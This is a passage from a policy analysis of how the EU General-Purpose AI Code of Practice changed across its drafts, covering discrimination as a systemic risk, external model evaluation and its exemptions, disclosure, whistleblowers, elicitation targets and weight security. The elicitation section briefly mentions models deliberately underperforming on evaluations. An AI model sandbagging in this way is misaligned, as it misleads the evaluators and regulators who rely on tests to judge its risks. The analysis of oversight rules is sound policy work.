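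The burden on small developers depends on how many of them the rules cover. The chairs expected this part of the code to cover only 5 to 15 providers. Hugging Face disagreed, because it saw more and more small teams building state-of-the-art systems. If Hugging Face was right, lighter duties for small companies or a higher threshold would be the better remedy, since the danger from a capable model doesn't depend on the size of the company that made it.

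Hugging Face did not get its way. All three risks stayed on the mandatory list.

### How discrimination left the list

The first draft's wording on discrimination echoed Recital 110 of the AI Act, including the phrase "individuals, communities or societies". In the second draft, the chairs kept discrimination as a risk but excluded intentional misuse of a model and added a note protecting lawful freedom of expression. The remaining risk was mainly that a biased model would spread illegal discrimination through automated decisions or the many products that other firms built on it.

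The second draft also divided risks into mandatory "selected systemic risks" and "additional risks for consideration", which included privacy infringements, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. Corporate Europe Observatory says this hierarchy gave companies a new lobbying opportunity, because they could ask for a risk to be moved from one list to the other. That is true, although the first draft had already separated six mandatory risks from others that signatories "may" identify. The second draft slightly strengthened the rules for risks on the lower list, because signatories now had to consider them.

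Google and Microsoft used identical wording in their lobby papers to ask for "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to become an optional risk. Corporate Europe Observatory concludes that the two competitors had coordinated their positions in detail. They could also have copied the text from a trade association, which would be a different kind of coordination.

The chairs moved discrimination to the optional list in the third draft, as the companies had asked. This does not prove that the companies caused the change, since their papers went to governments and the chairs gave their own reasons. The chairs said they had "sharpened" the list to focus on risks specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. They also "strongly emphasised" that they considered some of the dropped risks serious, but had found other laws better suited to addressing them.

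The first of these reasons does not fully explain the change. The second draft had already named "specific to high-impact capabilities" as one of the considerations behind its list, which included discrimination. Neither the AI Act nor this criterion had changed by March. The chairs must have started applying the criterion more strictly, and they did not explain why.

After the demotion, a signatory had to assess discrimination only if it judged the risk both reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. It no longer had to define risk tiers for discrimination, including a tier at which the risk would be unacceptable, because the third draft required tiers only for the four selected risks. Outside assessors would examine only the risks that the signatory had selected.

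### The reaction

In late March 2025, 5Rights Foundation and 15 other signatories sent their joint letter to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president in charge of technology. The signatories included Article 19, the Ada Lovelace Institute, the European Writers' Council and The Future Society, which works on AI governance. They feared that the chairs were "under huge pressure" to shrink the code so that more companies would sign, and argued that compromise had to have a limit.

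The letter's term "downgrading" is not entirely accurate. Only discrimination moved from the mandatory list to the optional one. Child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images had never been on the mandatory list. The first draft only asked participants how to deal with them, and the second put them among the additional risks. For these risks, the duty attached to the optional list changed. Providers had been required to consider every risk on it, but now had to select those that met the two conditions.

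The letter is more persuasive on the reasons for the change. In an explainer it quotes, the chairs said they wanted to make compliance "as easy as possible" by using a safety framework that "many companies are already using". The letter replies that all but one of the company frameworks cited in the explainer failed to deal meaningfully with human rights or child sexual abuse content. Google's and Meta's, for example, left out bias and discrimination. If the code follows what companies already do, it will leave out whatever risks they choose to neglect. Hugging Face had made much the same criticism of the first draft, although it wanted a very different list.

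The signatories also rejected the idea that discrimination should be left to the firms that build products. There is a case for giving duties to both those firms and the model providers. Whether a biased output is illegal often depends on how it is used, and the same bias might be harmless in a poem and unlawful in a hiring decision. But the bias may come from how the provider trained the model, which a downstream firm can do little about.

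Some of the AI Act's negotiators were also unhappy. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, eight current and former members of the European Parliament expressed "great concern" to Virkkunen. The joint letter says that Spain's former Council presidency, which had represented the governments in the negotiations, also supported the members' letter, published on 25 March.

### Two readings of "systemic risk"

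The legal dispute is about how to read the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65). The narrow reading goes like this:

1. The definition requires a systemic risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities.
2. Article 3(64) defines those as capabilities that "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models.
3. If much weaker models or ordinary software pose a risk too, it is not specific to the most advanced capabilities.
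4. Weaker models and ordinary software can discriminate on a large scale.
5. So discrimination is not, in general, a systemic risk, however serious it is.

On this reading, a risk must first be specific to high-impact capabilities, and the phrase "fundamental rights" later in the definition only describes one kind of effect that such a risk may have. The chairs of the safety working groups supported this narrow reading in a July 2025 statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. They called specificity the "core component" of the definition and urged the Commission to say that the obligations apply only to risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities".

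CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) sets out the broad reading. CDT is the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights organisation, whose European office also signed the joint letter. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Article 3(65) expressly includes negative effects on fundamental rights, and freedom from discrimination is a fundamental right.
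2. Recital 110 gives discrimination as an example of the risks that general-purpose models could pose.
3. The same recital says that systemic risks increase with a model's reach as well as its capabilities.
4. Many other products will rely on the most advanced models, so these models can spread an existing bias much further than ordinary software can.
5. So large-scale discrimination through such models is a systemic risk, even if weaker systems discriminate too.

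Recital 110, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reprints, supports the second and third premises. It lists "the dissemination of illegal, false, or discriminatory content" among the possible systemic risks.

CDT also draws on other parts of the Act. The serious incidents that providers must report include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, and the Commission can replace a technical standard with its own rules if the standard does not sufficiently address those rights. CDT finds it "perplexing" that the same failure should be acceptable in the code.

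The joint letter also cites the Commission's power to designate models because of their impact. This argument is weaker, because that power concerns which models the rules cover, not which risks their providers must assess.

The narrow reading is the stronger interpretation of Article 3(65) itself. The words "specific to" must mean something, and a recital can help interpret an article but cannot cancel part of it. The negotiators' letter cannot do so either, because it was written after the law was passed and represented only its signatories' views.

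But the narrow reading doesn't justify dropping discrimination as a whole category. The fourth premise is true of discrimination in general, while the definition applies to a particular risk from particular models. CDT cites research finding that as models became larger, they understood African-American English better but could become more prejudiced against its speakers. If this pattern holds for the most advanced models, some discrimination grows with capability and might qualify even on the narrow reading. Recital 110 would also make little sense if discrimination could never qualify.

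Academic work on systemic risk doesn't resolve the dispute. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) began with 1,781 documents, analysed 86 papers and found 13 categories of systemic risk, including structural discrimination and loss of control. But it treated systemic risks as large-scale threats to whole societies or economies. Hardly anyone denies that discrimination can be such a threat; the disagreement is over whether it also meets the requirement of specificity.

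On the best reading, therefore, a provider should check whether a form of discrimination is tied to its own model's advanced capabilities. The third draft allowed this in principle, but a provider could too easily decide there was nothing to check.

### Would other laws do the job?

The chairs' second reason for the demotion was that other rules deal better with these risks. They mentioned the AI Act's chapters on AI systems, meaning the products built with models, and three other EU laws. CDT went through them one by one:

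- **The AI Act's rules for systems.** A product can use a top-tier model without falling into any of the Act's regulated categories. Where the rules for high-risk systems do apply, the product's maker must manage only those risks that it can reasonably reduce through the product's design or through technical information. A bias inside the underlying model may not be one of them.
- **The General Data Protection Regulation.** This covers personal data. Whether it applies to a given model depends on a case-by-case assessment of whether the model is anonymous.
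- **The Digital Services Act.** Its duty to assess risks to fundamental rights applies only to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A company that only develops models is outside it.
- **The Digital Markets Act.** This applies to designated "gatekeepers", which include some model providers but not all, and it doesn't require them to assess risks to fundamental rights.

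The third draft made the problem worse. It required providers to document how they looked for identifiable biases in their training data, but not to share this with the firms building on their models. Those firms would carry most of the responsibility for discrimination without the information they needed to prevent it.

CDT makes one clear mistake in saying that the third draft left out environmental risks, which were on the optional list. Its account of the other laws is still a convincing answer to the chairs, because it shows that a biased model might not be covered by any of the sets of rules. But that gap may be something lawmakers need to fix, so it does not prove that the AI Act's definition of systemic risk covers discrimination.

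### What the final text restored

Discrimination did not return to the mandatory list. Instead, the chairs strengthened the duty to look for other risks, which now has three steps. A signatory must:

1. compile a list of risks that could come from its model and be systemic, using the five areas of harm named in Article 3(65), which include fundamental rights;
2. analyse the nature and sources of those risks;
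3. decide, on that basis, which of them are systemic risks from its model.

The code's examples, which signatories "will draw upon" in the first step, include non-discrimination, privacy, freedom of expression, democratic processes, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) therefore describes the duty as compiling a list that includes risks to fundamental rights. This is stronger than the third draft because a provider must now compile the list and can no longer stop after saying that it had not foreseen any such risk.

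The final text also gives fundamental rights more prominence among the sources of risk. "Discriminatory bias" had appeared in some form since the first draft. The chairs added capabilities that could cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights", and gave "disregard for fundamental rights" as an example of a model being misaligned with human values. They also included part of CDT's argument about scale, as the characteristics to consider now include whether a risk increases with the model's reach.

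However, reach is only a "contributing" characteristic, while being specific to high-impact capabilities is an "essential" one, so the narrow reading still determines which risks count. A provider can put discrimination on its initial list, conclude that less advanced models discriminate too, and assess it no further. If it decides that discrimination is a systemic risk, it must develop scenarios and analyse the risk much as it would for cyber offence.

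The provider makes this decision, but when compiling the list it must take into account relevant information from the AI Office and from the panel of independent scientific experts that advises on the Act. If either published evidence that discrimination was getting worse as models became more capable, a signatory would find it much harder to leave discrimination off the list.

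## What became of assessment by independent outsiders?

Under the EU code, providers mostly assess their own models. The main check is external assessment, in which people independent of the provider evaluate the model's systemic risks. All four versions of the code included external assessment, but they differed on when a provider had to arrange it. Soder and Oueslati (2025), in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, called mandatory external assessment before release arguably the most contentious measure in the drafting process.

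### Four versions of one duty

The table covers assessment before a model goes on the market.

| Version | When does a provider need an outsider? | Who qualifies? | What excuses the provider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | In principle always | The AI Office and "appropriate third-party evaluators", with no further definition | No specific exemption |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Only for a risk where the model may add to the danger from models already on the market, or where the provider lacks the expertise to assess it | The AI Office, assessors it recognises, or others with expertise, secure systems and sufficient independence | A good-faith search that finds nobody |
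| Third draft, March 2025 | By default | Independent external assessors | The model "can be deemed sufficiently safe" |
| Final text, July 2025 | By default, for each systemic risk | Evaluators with expertise and secure systems who do not depend on the provider and agree to protect its secrets | The model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, or the search fails |

The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* proposed a broad but unfinished duty of independent assessment. Outsiders might test the model, check the provider's evidence, judge its safeguards and review its safety policy. But the chairs asked participants when such testing would be "counterproductive or unnecessary", and how to allow for "the current immaturity of the industry". The draft's lack of exemptions is therefore weak evidence of how strict the chairs meant the duty to be.

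Five weeks later, in the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, they set out a decision tree. A provider would work through it separately for each systemic risk:

1. Can the provider show that its model adds no risk beyond that of top-tier models already on the EU market? If not, it needs an outside assessor.
2. Does it have the expertise and information to assess the risk itself? If not, it needs an outside assessor, whatever the answer to the first question.
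3. If it needs an assessor but cannot find a qualified one after a good-faith search, it may rely on its own assessment. It must explain this in its Model Report, the document about each model that goes to the AI Office.

The chairs explained the change in unusual detail. Providers had told them that few evaluators existed, that outside assessment could be unnecessary and onerous, and that the measure might become "a de facto pre-approval regime". Other participants wanted mandatory testing before release. The chairs tried to satisfy both sides by specifying when outside assessment was appropriate. They also reassured providers that the results were due only at release, and that providers could reject an assessor's advice if they recorded the disagreement.

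This was a large concession, because a company could have released its most capable model yet without outside assessment, as long as a competitor already sold a similar one and the company had enough in-house expertise.

The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* made outside assessment the default again, but commentators disagreed about whether this was progress. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, thought it had become harder for providers to "self-exclude". It was comparing the text with the second draft, and was right about the default. *Feedback on the Third Draft of the GPAI CoP*, from the German think tank cep, described external audits as "severely restricted" compared with earlier versions. This criticism had some merit relative to the first draft, which had no explicit exemption.

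In the final text, Samwald and colleagues kept outside assessment as the default but narrowed what it covers. The third draft required outside "systemic risk assessments, including model evaluations", whereas the final text requires only the evaluations. Outside evaluators must test the model, including how well its safeguards withstand attack. They do not have to review the provider's argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, which is where a company under commercial pressure has the most room to judge itself leniently.

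### The "similarly safe" exemption

The final text's first exemption depends on a comparison with a "safe reference model". This can be a model that was on the market before the code appeared, or one that has since gone through the code's full risk assessment. The provider must know the reference model well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The new model then has to meet three conditions for the risk in question:

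- the provider foresees no materially different way for the harm to happen;
- the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk;
- no other known difference, such as weaker safeguards, would materially raise it.

This test is much stricter than the second draft's. A provider needs detailed knowledge of the reference model, including access to its parameters, so it cannot simply cite a competitor's product.

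Two weak spots remain. A model from before July 2025 can serve as a reference even if no outsider ever tested it. A slightly better model may also skip outside evaluation, complete the rest of the process and become the reference for its successor. After many small updates, a provider's latest model could therefore be quite different from the last one an outsider examined. The requirement that risk must not materially increase limits this, but the provider judges at each step whether it has been met.

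### A provider that cannot find an evaluator

Suppose a provider already sells a top-tier model in the EU and wants to release another that is somewhat better at writing software, and therefore at attacking it. The provider looks for an outside evaluator but finds none.

The first draft required developers to ensure "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" and made no exception for those that looked for a tester and found none. Such a developer would have had to wait or ask the AI Office to do the testing. Its best argument for going ahead would have been that the general commitment applied only "as appropriate".

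Under the second draft, whether a provider had to look for an outside assessor would have depended on what its competitors were selling. A provider with its own experts would not have had to look if another company already sold an equally capable model with similar safeguards. If the new model went beyond everything on the market, the provider would have had to look for an assessor. If it failed to find one, it could have released the model based on its own tests and a written justification.

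Under the third draft, the provider would have had to show that the model was "sufficiently safe". The commitment left the details to a separate measure and did not itself mention providers that looked for an assessor and failed to find one. Read on its own, it would have kept a model that fell short of that standard off the market until an assessor was found.

Under the final text, the new model might count as similarly safe for biological weapons but not for cyber offence, unless it had improved only slightly at cyber offence. For that risk, the provider would have to start searching for outside evaluators early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notify any it identified. If it still could not appoint anyone, it could go ahead without an outside evaluation. But it would have to allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk was acceptable,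 and justify its use of the exemption in the Model Report.

So the provider in this example can probably release its model under the final text, much as it could under the second draft, but it now has to search first, even if a rival's model is just as capable. In theory, the extra uncertainty should stop the release of a model close to the limit, though the provider decides how much weight to give that uncertainty.

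### Testing after release

The rules for outside testing after release met much less opposition and became firmer. The first draft only required providers to "enable meaningful independent testing" as appropriate. The chairs noted that few respondents had objected, and in the second draft they added a safe harbour to protect evaluators who act in good faith from legal or financial consequences. One of that draft's suggested performance indicators would have let evaluators publish their findings after 60 days.

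Under the final text, a provider must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of its model on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards, and must publish its criteria for choosing them. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it normally cannot delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days. The exemption for similarly safe models applies here too, but failing to find evaluators does not by itself exempt a provider.

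### What companies objected to

Microsoft set out its case in two papers, which its German subsidiary filed with the German parliament's lobby register (Lobbyregister, *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz*, 2025). The first, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, focused on access. Microsoft objected to giving evaluators computing budgets, engineering support and "non-restrictive" access to models. It argued that this went far beyond existing practice, in which developers gave selected assessors access under strict security and confidentiality rules.

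The second paper, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, went further and asked the chairs to make outside assessment voluntary. Microsoft argued that few experts could assess systemic risks at the model level, that the science was young, and that no one had settled how to tell a valid external test from a poor one. It said a mandate would therefore use up limited safety resources "without clear value" and would go beyond the AI Act.

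Microsoft's alternative was narrower than even the second draft. Microsoft wanted the code to encourage outside assessment only when a model posed additional risks, the provider lacked the expertise to assess them, and a qualified assessor was available. The second draft had required outside assessment if either of the first two conditions was met. Microsoft's version would hardly ever have applied to a company with a large safety team.

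Trade associations made similar complaints. According to Slaughter and May, a law firm, some tech industry bodies called the third draft's external risk assessments "burdensome". CCIA, an association of technology companies, argued more generally on its blog that "regulatory overreach" could put signatories at a disadvantage (Disruptive Competition Project's *How to Finalise the GPAI Code*). This is a difficulty for any voluntary code, because a company that refuses to sign can avoid obligations that its rivals accept.

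The shortage of evaluators was the companies' best practical argument, and the final text addresses it by exempting companies that search for evaluators without success. It also addresses part of the concern about trade secrets by requiring evaluators who need confidential information to agree to protect it and to have suitable security. But Microsoft did not get a voluntary measure, or most of what it wanted on access. Evaluators are to receive adequate computing budgets, engineering support and, where appropriate, access to the model's internal workings. The text gives 20 business days as enough time for most evaluations.

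### Does the AI Act allow such a duty?

In the same Verfassungsblog article that criticised the drafting procedure, Martin Ebers argued that the third draft went beyond the law. In his view, Article 55(1)(a) and Recital 114 call for model evaluation and adversarial testing but not for independent external risk assessments. He argued that a code exists to clarify the Act's duties and that adding to them would bypass the legislature, but he did not claim that outside assessment was unreasonable.

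Neither Article 55(1)(a), on evaluating models, nor Article 55(1)(b), on assessing and mitigating systemic risks, specifies who must do the work. Recital 114, however, provides for either internal testing or independent external testing, "as appropriate".

Microsoft took this to mean that each provider may choose between internal and external testing. The chairs read it as allowing the code to specify when external testing is appropriate. The wording allows both readings, but the chairs' is a little better. "As appropriate" normally refers to what the circumstances call for, and it would add very little if providers could always choose internal testing.

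Ebers did not use the Act's drafting history, which gives his argument some support. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023) records that the European Parliament's version would have required "independent experts" to help design and test foundation models, an earlier name for general-purpose models. The final articles contain no such requirement, so a court could infer that lawmakers had considered a universal duty and rejected it.

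But that doesn't settle whether a voluntary code may include a conditional duty to use outside assessors. Article 56 expects codes to set out measures and procedures for assessing systemic risks, so the drafters had to do more than repeat Article 55. A code that could never choose one lawful method over another would be little use. Signatories also agree to the duty, and a provider that doesn't sign can still try to show that its internal testing was good enough. Ebers relied partly on the legal limits that apply when the Commission formally approves a code, a power the Commission has since lost.

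His argument therefore works best against an unconditional duty like the one in the first draft. It is weaker against the third draft and weaker still against the final text, which requires outsiders only for model evaluations, an activity that Article 55 names. In practice, though, if the AI Office treats the code as the normal way to comply, companies that have not signed it may still feel pressure to hire outside evaluators, which the Act does not clearly require.

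### The case for a firm duty

Soder of interface and Oueslati of The Future Society replied to the companies while the third draft was open for comment. They argued mainly that a company testing its own general-purpose model has a conflict of interest, because testing involves many choices of method and the company can influence the result by how it makes them. They compared this to writing your own exam and then marking it.

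They also argued that a mandate would ease the shortage of evaluators by giving new evaluation organisations a reason to enter the market, which would increase capacity and lower prices. Small providers would benefit most because they cannot hire every kind of specialist themselves. An assessment, they argued, was a minimal expense for companies spending millions or even billions on training. Firms that build products on a model would also get independent information about it, which they usually lack the bargaining power to demand.

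This market argument is at least partly convincing. If regulators wait for enough evaluators to exist before requiring evaluations, few people will have a reason to become evaluators. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires yearly independent audits of very large online platforms, even though that audit industry was also new. But expertise in biological weapons or cyberattacks takes years to build, and a legal duty cannot create it in time for the next model release.

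They cite Enron, Wirecard and Boeing as evidence against relying on internal checks, but Enron and Wirecard both had outside auditors who approved their accounts for years. Those two scandals are better evidence that outside assessors also need to be independent.

Soder and Oueslati asked for assessment by default, with an exemption only if a four-week search found no qualified assessor. The final text closely matches this part of their proposal, with a search period of twenty business days, or four weeks. That does not prove that the chairs took it from them, since others may have suggested the same period. The chairs also kept the exemption for similarly safe models, which Soder and Oueslati had not wanted.

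### How independent are the evaluators?

The final text defines "independent external" quite strictly. The evaluator must not depend on the provider financially, operationally or in its management, and must be free to reach its own conclusions. The provider may not store or analyse the evaluator's test runs without permission, and the evaluator controls the publication of its findings.

Even so, an evaluator needs the provider's cooperation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that developers have considerable influence over the terms of an evaluation, and that assessors who want access to future models may feel pressure to avoid damaging findings. A firm with only one or two large clients would be especially vulnerable to this pressure. The code does not define when ordinary fees become financial dependence.

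People outside the company cannot easily check whether an evaluator is independent. *Audit Cards* (2025) noted that the third draft appeared to require checks for conflicts of interest but did not explicitly require providers to report them in the Model Report. The final text largely leaves this gap. A provider must explain its choice of evaluator by reference to the qualification criteria, but these cover expertise, information security and confidentiality, while independence is in the glossary. Adding a short declaration of interests to the Model Report would be an easy improvement.

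### How much of the duty is left?

Much of the original duty survived. Outside testing before release is still the default, and providers must now give evaluators specified kinds of access, time and resources, which the first draft left open. The post-release rules are clearly stronger. The second draft weakened the duty, the third restored the default, and the final text made the duty more precise but limited it to model evaluations, so the drafting of this provision did not steadily shift in the companies' favor.

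The biggest loss is a guaranteed fallback. The first draft named the AI Office as a possible tester, so an outsider could still examine a model when private evaluators were in short supply. In the final text, the AI Office may offer support to smaller companies, but nobody is required to test a model if its provider can't find an independent evaluator. A model with new and dangerous abilities could therefore reach the market tested only by its provider, most likely in the fields where experts are scarcest.

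It is harder to tell how signatories have used these rules. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission's powers to request information, obtain access to models or order recalls began only a year later, according to ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). During that first year, a provider that stretched an exemption faced little risk of formal enforcement. *Frontier AI Auditing*, from January 2026, still described the small number of qualified assessors as a possible constraint on the duty. It also listed Meta and Chinese AI companies among the notable companies that had not signed.

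The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compares the safety practices of eight companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, with the final text of the code. Some of the eight had not signed the code, so the comparison is not a record of compliance.

The best evidence would be the Model Reports, which go to the AI Office and in which signatories must either explain their choice of evaluator or justify not having one. Signatories have to publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They must include high-level results and a description of the safeguards, but they don't have to disclose whether they relied on an exemption. The AI Office could publish yearly totals for each exemption without exposing any company's secrets, and outsiders could then see whether independent evaluation was the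 default in practice.

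## What became of the promises on disclosure, whistleblowers, security and measurable targets?

The rest of the Safety and Security chapter deals mainly with what a provider must do itself and whom it must tell. During drafting, duties owed to the AI Office mostly survived, and some became stricter, while duties to inform or help anyone else mostly shrank.

The table compares the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* with the final text by Samwald and colleagues. For provisions that first appeared in the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, it quotes that version and marks it "2nd".

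| Provision | First wording | Final wording | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing frameworks and model reports | Transparency "by publishing" both | "a summarised version", and only "if and insofar as necessary" | Weakened |
| Whistleblowers | "implement whistleblowing channels and afford appropriate whistleblowing protections" | "not retaliating in any form" is one example of a healthy risk culture | Weakened |
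| Performance indicators | 2nd: "Potential Key Performance Indicators" | None | Dropped |
| Effort spent on finding dangerous capabilities | 2nd: "roughly matching the elicitation efforts spent on their leading non-safety research projects" | "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation" | Comparison dropped |
| Sharing safety methods | "strive" to make the best evaluations, tools and practices "widely accessible" | "recognise the advantages of collaborative efficiency" | Dropped as a commitment |
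| Security against theft | Measures "proportional to systemic risk indicators or tiers of severity" | "define a goal that specifies the threat actors" | Stricter than the first draft, looser than the third |
| Research on SL4 security | 2nd: "encouraged to implement and advance research on more stringent security mitigations" | None | Dropped |
| Risk tiers | "a tier of severity at which the level of risk would be considered intolerable" | "at least one systemic risk tier that has not been reached" | Mixed |
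| Forecasts | "best effort estimates of timelines" | "estimates of timelines", with justifications | Kept |
| Framework reviews | "an annual assessment" | "every 12 months", or sooner if there is cause | Kept |
| Release decisions | "a process to decide whether to proceed or not" | "will only proceed" if the risks are acceptable | Strengthened |
| Serious incidents | "without undue delay" | First report within two to 15 days | Strengthened |

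### What the public sees, and what the AI Office sees

Under the first draft, signatories would have published a Safety and Security Framework, which sets out how a company manages systemic risk in general, and Model Reports, which apply that framework to particular models. Companies could black out commercial secrets, but only where revealing them would do harm "disproportionate to the societal benefit".

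The second draft let companies publish "similar documents" instead, such as the model cards or system cards that usually accompany a new model. The chairs said providers had complained that publishing Model Reports was too burdensome and went beyond the AI Act. The chairs also presented the right to redact commercial secrets as a concession, but the first draft already contained it in almost the same words, so the real concession was letting companies publish a substitute document.

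By March 2025, the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* required publication only "where necessary" to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The final text kept that condition and required only summaries. It also dropped the test that weighed commercial secrecy against the benefit to society, so a company may remove whatever is necessary to protect sensitive commercial information.

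The word "necessary" could greatly weaken public disclosure, because a provider can argue that the AI Office already has the full report and the public doesn't need a summary. Under the code, readers should interpret its measures in light of their purpose, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risk, and outside researchers can hardly help with that if they know nothing. Still, the wording gives companies that prefer to say little an excuse to do so, though those that already publish long system cards will probably continue.

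The AI Office gets much more. The final Model Report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, an explanation of how the company intends the model to behave, and a high-level account of how it plans to develop the model over the next six months. The AI Office receives the report without redactions, except those that national security laws require.

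But it may receive the report later than the chairs first planned. In the first draft, signatories had to send the report "ahead of the decisions" it concerned, in particular before putting a new model on the market. Providers worried that this looked like asking for permission, so the second draft made the report due on the day of release. Under the final text, a company acting in good faith can take up to 15 more business days if it straight away sends an interim report explaining why it thinks the risks are acceptable.

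The first draft also required the company to send the AI Office the same report it used for its own decision. The chairs removed this requirement after respondents warned that it would be onerous and could distort internal decisions. For example, the chairs said, a legal department might insist on approving research into systemic risks before staff could begin. That worry is sensible, but the change lets a company write one document for its managers and a more carefully worded one for its regulator.

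The final text also drops an early promise that signatories would notify the AI Office if they had strong reason to believe that a substantial systemic risk "might materialise". The closest duty it contains is to update a Model Report when something seriously undermines the report's argument that the risks are acceptable.

### Whistleblowers

Employees often know about a problem long before a regulator does, so protecting whistleblowers partly makes up for what companies don't publish. Whistleblower protection started as a separate commitment. The second draft set out the main duties under Directive 2019/1937, the EU's general whistleblowing law, such as acknowledging a report within seven days and giving feedback within three months. It also encouraged companies with fewer than 50 employees to adopt similar protections.

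The third draft replaced this with a shorter promise not to retaliate against "any worker" who gave the authorities information about systemic risks. The final text puts whistleblowing under a measure that requires signatories to promote a "healthy risk culture". It lists seven examples of such a culture, including telling workers every year about the company's whistleblower policy and not retaliating against people who report systemic risks to the authorities.

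That last example is worded more broadly than the third draft. It covers "any person" with work-related information and names several forms of retaliation, including demotion, legal action and a hostile work environment. But it is only an example of an indicator, in a list joined by "and/or". A company that punished a whistleblower would find it hard to claim a healthy risk culture, but it could still try to do so by citing the other six indicators.

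The directive still applies, because Article 87 of the AI Act extends it to people who report infringements of the Act. But the change from the third draft matters for someone who sees a danger and can't identify a breach. Suppose an engineer thinks a model is much closer to helping with a biological attack than the company's tests suggest. Under the third draft, the engineer could have gone to the AI Office and relied on the company's promise, but under the final text they may first have to work out whether the danger is an infringement. It might well be, since failing to mitigate a systemic risk breaches the Act, but employees shouldn't need legal advice to know whether they can report a danger.

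The promise would probably have mattered most to staff outside the EU, where many of the leading developers' engineers work and an EU directive is less useful in practice.

### Targets that an official can check

The second draft attached "potential" key performance indicators to many of its commitments. The part on systemic risk had 49, about half with a numerical target. The chairs called the indicators preliminary and asked for comments. The third draft dropped them all, and the chairs told participants not to expect them back.

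One of the deleted indicators, on elicitation, shows what a target can do that a general aim can't. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can. A model may fail a test when simply asked a question, then pass with better instructions, extra tools or more training. If evaluators don't do this work, they may conclude that a dangerous model is harmless.

Companies already do elicitation work for their products because they want the products to perform well. The second draft therefore asked them to put roughly as much effort into it for the most severe risks as they put into their leading non-safety research projects. The indicator set the target at 75% of the engineering hours, or 33% for lower tiers of risk.

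If engineers had spent 4,000 hours getting the best out of a model for the company's largest non-safety project, the target for the most severe risks would have been 3,000 hours. An official could have asked for the time records and checked them against that target. If the company had spent only 600 hours on those risks, it would have had to explain the shortfall.

The final text instead requires "at least a state-of-the-art level" of elicitation. Evaluators must at least match what people trying to misuse the model could achieve, and must try to stop the model from deliberately underperforming. This is a demanding standard, but to enforce it an official must establish what the state of the art is and then show that the company fell short, and the company will usually know more about both.

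The indicator had faults too. Hours measure effort, not results, so a slow team would score better than a good one. A company could split its largest project into smaller ones to lower the target. It was also unclear whether the comparison was with all the hours spent on that project or only those spent on elicitation, which could differ greatly. The final standard is closer to what matters, which is whether the tests find what an attacker would find. It would have been best to keep that standard and also make companies report the hours.

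The final text requires a Model Report to describe how the company elicited the model's abilities and what resources its evaluation teams received. The AI Office can therefore still ask why a safety team got so little, but it has no agreed figure to compare the amount with.

Some of the deleted indicators were no loss. Nine of the numerical targets were 100%, and most of these only repeated the commitment they belonged to. One measured the percentage of identified risks with an unacceptable tier, but the draft already required such a tier for every identified risk. A few other indicators survived in a different form. The second draft's indicators on a chief risk officer and a board committee became part of a model arrangement in the final text. A company that follows this arrangement is presumed to have allocated responsibility properly.

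The more serious losses were targets that would have cost money or staff time:

- Large companies were to spend 10% of their research hours on exploratory safety research. The final text requires open-ended testing but gives no amount.
- Someone was to have reproduced half of the evaluations used as evidence for the highest risk tier. Reproducibility is still required, but successful reproduction by others is only one way of showing it.
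- Large companies were to share at least three new evaluation tools with five or more other providers or evaluators.

### Sharing safety methods

That last target belonged to a commitment that also disappeared. The first draft asked signatories to "strive" to make their best evaluations and tools widely available. The second committed them to sharing best practices, with particular attention to small and new providers. It also told companies to consider hiring extra staff for this work so that it wouldn't take time away from safety research.

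The final text mentions sharing only in a recital, where signatories "recognise the advantages" of sharing evaluation methods or infrastructure but don't commit to doing so.

There are good reasons to limit sharing, and the second draft already allowed exceptions for them. Test questions about biological weapons could help someone train a model to answer them, and published tests can leak into training data and become useless. The draft also allowed exceptions for public security and commercial secrets. Small developers lose most from dropping the commitment, which would have given them more shared, public research. Hugging Face had complained that they depend on such research to assess risks at all.

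### Security against theft

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the provider's safeguards, so most of the other commitments are much less useful if the weights aren't secure.

The first draft specified no level of protection, and participants were asked which standards should apply. The second draft specified SL3, on a scale of five security levels developed by RAND, an American research organisation. SL3 is meant to stop well-resourced attackers who don't work for a state, including insiders. The draft "encouraged" companies that expected attacks from states to implement and research protection at SL4 or above.

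The third draft made this encouragement part of the commitment. Signatories would meet SL3 as a minimum and also reach stricter levels, such as SL4 or SL5, in the way that the draft's detailed measures set out.

The final text no longer names a security level. Each provider sets its own Security Goal, in which it must state which attackers it intends to stop. At a minimum, these must include insiders and "non-state external threats", which the glossary defines as attackers comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. That is very close to RAND's description of the attackers that SL3 should stop, so the final text keeps most of the substance of SL3 without the label.

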